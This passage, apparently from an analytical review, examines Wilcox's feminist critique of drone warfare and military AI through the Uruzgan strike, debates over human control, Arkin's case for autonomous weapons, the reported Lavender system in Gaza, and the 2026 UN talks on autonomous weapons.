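Uruzgan is an awkward main example for an article about algorithms. As Gregory points out, helicopters fired the missiles, the strike was not a targeted killing, and there is little sign that anyone used metadata or algorithms to choose the vehicles. There was some talk that a wanted man might be in one of them, but nothing clearly linked the intercepted radio messages to the vehicles. Gregory calls the attack "in effect, a signature strike", because observers judged the group hostile from how it moved and behaved.

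We can therefore learn a lot from the Uruzgan case about Wilcox's visual and affective modes, but very little about the algorithmic one. Wilcox could reply that the crew followed a crude algorithm of their own (men in a convoy at night are hostile), but by that definition most human judgement is algorithmic. A supporter of automation could even use the case against Wilcox, because it was people who wanted to fire and who changed "children" to "adolescents", and software might have left the first report unchanged. Wilcox's better reply would be that people choose the categories that software uses, but the Uruzgan case isn't evidence of how software applies them.

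Holder gives a different warning, against treating the transcript of the Predator crew's talk at Uruzgan as a guide to the whole US drone programme. Writers began to do this after freedom of information requests, when Uruzgan became the only drone operation whose details the public could read. The transcript combines the crew's intercom with their radio traffic, so it includes everything the crew said, the air controller's words only when he was speaking to aircraft on their channel, and nothing from dozens of other people. Holder cites an estimate that keeping one Predator or Reaper in operation for 24 hours takes 61 people deployed abroad and 149 in the United States.

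He gives an example of how the transcript can mislead. Just before the attack, the sensor operator told the crew's intelligence coordinator to remember "Killchain!" The crew's safety observer explained to investigators that typing "kill chain" into the chat room was a way of telling everyone to keep irrelevant messages out of it. The journalist Andrew Cockburn took the remark as a reminder to focus on the business at hand. It does sound like a call to get on with the killing, but the coordinator had no part in aiming weapons, and the helicopters were due to fire first.

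Holder doesn't discuss Wilcox, but the warning applies because Wilcox draws on the same transcript. One crew's ugly remarks are poor evidence of what drone crews in general feel. The point about gender is better supported, because the analysts in Florida, who kept reporting children, also used the label "MAM" (military-aged male) in their messages.

The military's investigators disagreed about how much blame the crew deserved. Major General Timothy McHale listed four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision to attack, and poorly defined terms. He accused the crew of a bias towards using force and of failing to pass on assessments accurately. Brigadier General Robert Otto, who then investigated the crew specifically, agreed on the basic facts but thought McHale had overstated the crew's part.

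Both views have some support. Holder notes that the decision to attack seems to have surprised the crew. Gregory's timeline also shows that there was little supervision. The captain on night duty at the operations centre in Kandahar had been in the post for three weeks, and the three more senior officers were asleep. But the ground commander relied heavily on the crew's reports, and the crew had passed on a firm sighting of children as a "possible" one.

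Some people who watched the same video wanted to check before anyone fired. Gregory writes that after the shift changed in Kandahar, the new captain asked a military lawyer for advice, and the staff agreed to send another helicopter team to stop the vehicles and find out who was in them, but the attack came first. This is a problem for any strong version of Wilcox's argument, because the same images and labels did not lead everyone to the same conclusion. Rank, experience and timing also mattered.

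### Bousquet's and Howell's objections

Two objections that critics raised in the 2015 symposium on *Bodies of Violence* also bear on the later article. In *Secular Bodies of Pain and the Posthuman Martial Corps* (2015), on the blog The Disorder of Things, Bousquet asked whether a military that cares mainly about efficiency might weaken old gender hierarchies. A woman can operate a drone as well as a man, and Bousquet suggested that some disabilities might even make it easier to graft technology onto a body. He accepted that discrimination persists, but expected militaries to develop new and less familiar ways of ranking people.

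Wilcox agreed that scholars should look out for these, but was wary of theories which imply that feminist and anti-racist criticism is out of date. That is only a partial answer. The 2017 article suggests a better one, that gender can matter less for the operator while still counting heavily against the person on the screen. Gregory quotes a female sensor operator, nicknamed Sparkle, who watched villagers collect a man's remains after a strike and said, "It's just a dead body". Besides, efficiency will only erode a bad category if its mistakes hurt the people who use it, and officials who count dead men as combatants may never notice their mistakes.

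Hill's book *On Posthuman War* seems to go further than Bousquet. According to PRIO's *Book Review*, Hill presents people in war as products of an entanglement of data and matter that categories like race and gender cannot fully explain, and the reviewer contrasts this with Wilcox's article. It seems too early to give up on gender as an explanation, because US officials were still writing separate standards for civilian men and women during Trump's first term. Hill's view may still prove true of some future system.

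Howell's objection that feminist theory should not absorb anti-racist, postcolonial and disability scholarship matters more for race. In *Bodies, and Violence*, Howell (2015) also argued that Butler's work is of limited help in understanding the racist and Eurocentric strands in feminist thought about violence. Howell pointed instead to the writer Audre Lorde's debates with the radical feminist Mary Daly, and to the anti-racist feminism that followed.

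Wilcox replied that feminist theory was a starting point and "not meant to be exclusive". Wilcox wrote that anti-racist, anti-colonial and disability theorists had influenced the book, though it had not developed their ideas as fully. Wilcox also accepted that feminists had sometimes supported violence, as when American feminist groups backed the war in Afghanistan. In this reply, Wilcox conceded much of Howell's point. The 2017 article remains open to the same criticism, because its case against the perfect algorithm rests on gender. Wilcox gave race a more central place in the 2023 chapter on killer robots.

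## What does the critique imply for autonomous weapons and military AI?

Debates about military AI often focus on whether a human is still "in the loop", which usually means a person must approve each attack. (Someone "on the loop" only supervises the weapon and can stop it.) In a short passage of *Bodies of Violence*, Wilcox argues that this worry assumes a doubtful picture of the human (pp. 143–144). Supporters of automation hope it will eliminate mistakes, because a chaotic battle can overwhelm a person's judgement. Critics want to keep people involved as a "fail-safe", because they believe only humans can make moral decisions and answer for them. Wilcox objects that these critics treat "the human" as a known quantity in a zero-sum contest with machines, in which war must become less human as it becomes more technological. One of her examples is Peter W. Singer, who wrote *Wired for War*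 and said that humankind was starting to lose its 5,000-year monopoly on fighting war.

According to Wilcox, these critics fear losing the moral subject of liberalism, an individual who reasons without undue outside pressure. On the posthuman view, no drone crew reasons that independently. Wilcox would rather ask what new relations precision warfare produces.

This is a good objection to the view that a person's presence guarantees a moral decision, but it is weaker against the view that a person only needs to be answerable. Courts can convict officers who acted under pressure and on other people's information. One can think that an officer should know what he is bombing and be able to refuse without believing that anyone's mind is perfectly independent.

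Wilcox also describes automation in surveillance as well as in firing (p. 146). In 2011 the US Air Force deployed Gorgon Stare, a set of nine cameras on one drone that could follow movements around an entire town. The military was collecting more drone video than it could use, so it worked with DARPA, its advanced research agency, on software to control the cameras and help process the data. Wilcox borrows Haraway's phrase "god-trick" for this kind of seeing, which is presented as coming from nowhere and therefore as neutral. Requiring a human to approve each strike would not change this way of seeing.

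The critique gives reason to doubt that autonomous weapons will be less biased or more lawful than soldiers. People still have to decide what a fighter looks like, choose the examples the software learns from, and set the score at which it fires. If they treat men as suspects, the software probably will too, and on a larger scale. The critique also casts doubt on the belief that adding a human makes targeting just, since humans were involved at every stage of the Uruzgan strike.

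### Swarms and killer robots

In the 2017 article on drone swarms, Wilcox argues that the future of war will be the leaderless swarm rather than the robot soldier, an individual machine that replaces an idealised male fighter. In a typical design, each drone follows simple rules about its neighbours, such as keeping a certain distance and passing on what it detects, and the group's behaviour emerges from many small adjustments. Wilcox predicts that swarms "will become technologies of racialisation".

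Wilcox's argument depends on the swarm describing both sides, since militaries build swarms of drones and also picture the "terrorist" enemy as swarm-like. The danger seems to be that people who imagine their enemies as insects have already stopped seeing them as human, and the usual response to a plague of insects is to exterminate it. Wilcox also asks whether "becoming-insect" might be a feminist utopia, moving from the Borg of *Star Trek* and the film *Alien* to Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *Herland*, a novel about a society of women.

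Novels and films can show how people imagine swarms, but not whom militaries will attack with them. Better evidence would be a case of a military using swarms against one population and refusing to use them against another in similar circumstances. Whether or not the comparison with insects is convincing, swarms do challenge the idea of a human in the loop, because a commander can approve an area and a task for several hundred drones but could hardly approve each attack.

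Wilcox returned to the idea of the human in the loop in "No Humans in the Loop: Killer Robots, Race and AI", a 2023 chapter in *Feminist AI*. Johnson's 2025 review of the book says the chapter is about "what we mean by human". Harrison's review groups it with work that uses military history to explore why people regard technology as masculine. Both descriptions fit the 2015 passage, and the title adds race as a topic, but neither reviewer sets out the chapter's argument.

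### The case for autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. He starts from how badly soldiers sometimes behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

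Arkin argues that a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin also expects it to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to a story one already believes, which he connects with the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report their crimes. Arkin argues that robots might eventually do better than people, though he doesn't claim they would be perfect.

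Arkin also designed a component, the "ethical governor", to enforce this. The governor compares a proposed attack with a list of prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it would breach any of them. The robot can attack only if it also has an order or obligation to attack that kind of target. Finally, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and searches for a weapon or an aim point that would reduce it. Arkin has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons, but not a permanent ban, until researchers can show that the weapons meet this standard.

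The philosopher Vincent Müller goes further, arguing in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) that these weapons would probably reduce suffering in war overall. He denies that they would take responsibility away from humans, and thinks they would make it easier to hold people to account for war crimes. He also doubts that they would make war more likely, especially compared with the remote-controlled weapons that states already have. He and Thomas Simpson have argued for regulating how manufacturers design and build them, as governments do with other dangerous machines.

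Arkin is most persuasive on fear and revenge. In Uruzgan, fear for the troops on the ground helped to make travellers look like attackers, and a machine that feels no fear might have waited. But his governor can only refuse to attack civilians if they have already been identified as civilians, and Wilcox's argument is about how people and machines make that identification. If every man in a convoy is labelled "combatant", the governor will apply the law correctly to false information. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz add that much of the worst killing in history was systematic, so removing passion doesn't remove the danger.

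A trial could settle part of this disagreement. Testers would show the same scenes to human crews and to an autonomous system, then count the wrongful attacks each made by the victims' sex, age and ethnicity. If the system made fewer wrongful attacks on every group, Arkin would be largely right about the moment of attack. If it made fewer overall but more on unarmed young men, Wilcox's worry would have strong support.

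The testers would need to know who the people in the scenes really were. If they relied on records that count dead men as combatants by default, they would miss the system's mistakes. If the system were also trained on such records, it would repeat their errors, and the next test would count those errors as correct.

Testing Müller's claims requires different evidence, on whether states with autonomous weapons attack more often and whether anyone faces punishment when the weapons kill the wrong people. Even good results on all of these questions would not fully answer Wilcox's critique, because a war can be unjust even if its weapons have a low error rate.

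### Prohibition and meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful human control", which means that a person must have enough understanding of an attack, and enough power over it, to be answerable for it. In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, argued that this requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon must also have been tested and its operators trained. Most states in the UN talks accept that humans should keep some control, but they disagree about whether to call it "meaningful", and the usual alternative is "appropriate".

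The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) calls for a prohibition on the military use of AI. In a submission to the UN, it argues that "governance is insufficient in the face of the profits and power" that developers seek. The prohibition would cover software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack by themselves. This is a very large demand, because armies can also use AI for translation, logistics and mine clearance, often in the same form as civilians do, and inspectors would struggle to tell military use from civilian use.

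In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the international law scholar Machiko Kanetake keeps the idea of meaningful human control but asks which humans it refers to. Kanetake reads the debate through liberal feminism, critical race feminism and postmodern feminism, using each to reconsider which people take part in controlling these weapons and which are absent. A liberal feminist might start with how few women design the systems or negotiate about them, while a critical race feminist might start with the people states use them against. The postmodern reading is probably closest to Wilcox, who questions the idea of "the human" itself.

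The legal scholar Emily Jones argues, in a book that Völkerrechtsblog discusses, that humans and machines "are already working together to make life/death decisions". She says the debate on autonomous weapons overlooks these collaborations because lawyers imagine humans and machines as separable. Suchman (2025), in *l/legal War*, would extend meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance, and looks beyond arms control to the ways of thinking that sustain militarism. This seems a useful extension of Wilcox's argument, because an operator with 30 seconds to decide can do little about a war that a legislature never debated.

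Wilcox has not clearly sided with either camp. The 2015 discussion of the loop and the abstract of the swarms article contain no call for a ban, and neither review of the 2023 chapter reports one. Wilcox's associations are not good grounds for inferring an endorsement. The critique could support a ban, on the grounds that no human supervisor will make these weapons just, but it could equally lead someone to think that a ban on "killer robots" would leave crewed aircraft and ordinary drones looking respectable.

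### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military's reported use of AI in Gaza is a test of Wilcox's arguments, though the analysis that follows is not Wilcox's own. CFFP's *Militarising Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a feminist briefing, calls Gaza "a war lab for the future" and distinguishes keeping a human in the loop from meaningful human control. Reports about one system, Lavender, show why this distinction matters.

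Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. They said the software scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90 percent accurate, and received broad permission to use its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

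If the 90 percent accuracy figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Checking that each person was a man would have caught few of these errors. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 names with 100 errors, 10 of them women, the check would remove the 10 women and leave 90 errors among 990 names. Accuracy would rise from 90 to about 91 percent.

These reports support Wilcox's doubts about keeping a human in the loop, since a human approved each target but had neither the time nor the information to disagree. They also support the claim that people build their categories into software. One source told Abraham that the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in the training data and included civil defence workers, so the system could have learned to classify rescuers as militants. Officers said that before the war they had individually targeted only senior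 commanders in this way, and that after the attacks of 7 October 2023 the army extended the practice to the lowest ranks. The army's commanders made that decision, and the software made it practical by finding enough names.

Other parts of the critique fit less well. Officers said they often used unguided bombs on junior suspects because they did not want to waste expensive ones, so these killings did not depend on precise weapons. They also reported that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking militant. Deaths are hard to call accidental when someone has fixed the number in advance, although fixing a number does resemble the risk calculations Wilcox describes. The reports also settle little about race. Almost everyone in Gaza is Palestinian, so ethnicity could not have helped the software tell one resident from another. Showing that race made the limits on civilian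 deaths so permissive would require comparing them with the limits the same army sets elsewhere.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess proportionality before each strike. Both accounts could be partly true, since hurried officers can treat the database's output as final even if their orders forbid it. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how often they rejected one, would help show how accurate each account is.

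### The UN talks

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people decided on the attacks and carried them out. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore not cover it, and states have not agreed on even that limited a treaty. Their talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions there require consensus, so any one of those countries can block them.

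The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be viewed less favorably.

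States took most of a night to agree on a verb. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a majority of states began the week wanting to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, they accepted first a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, and finally an instrument of unsettled legal status. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. Løvold campaigns for a treaty and is not neutral, but the final wording is consistent with this account. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

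As of early December 2026, the general law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) did so after talks under the same convention disappointed them, but neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty.
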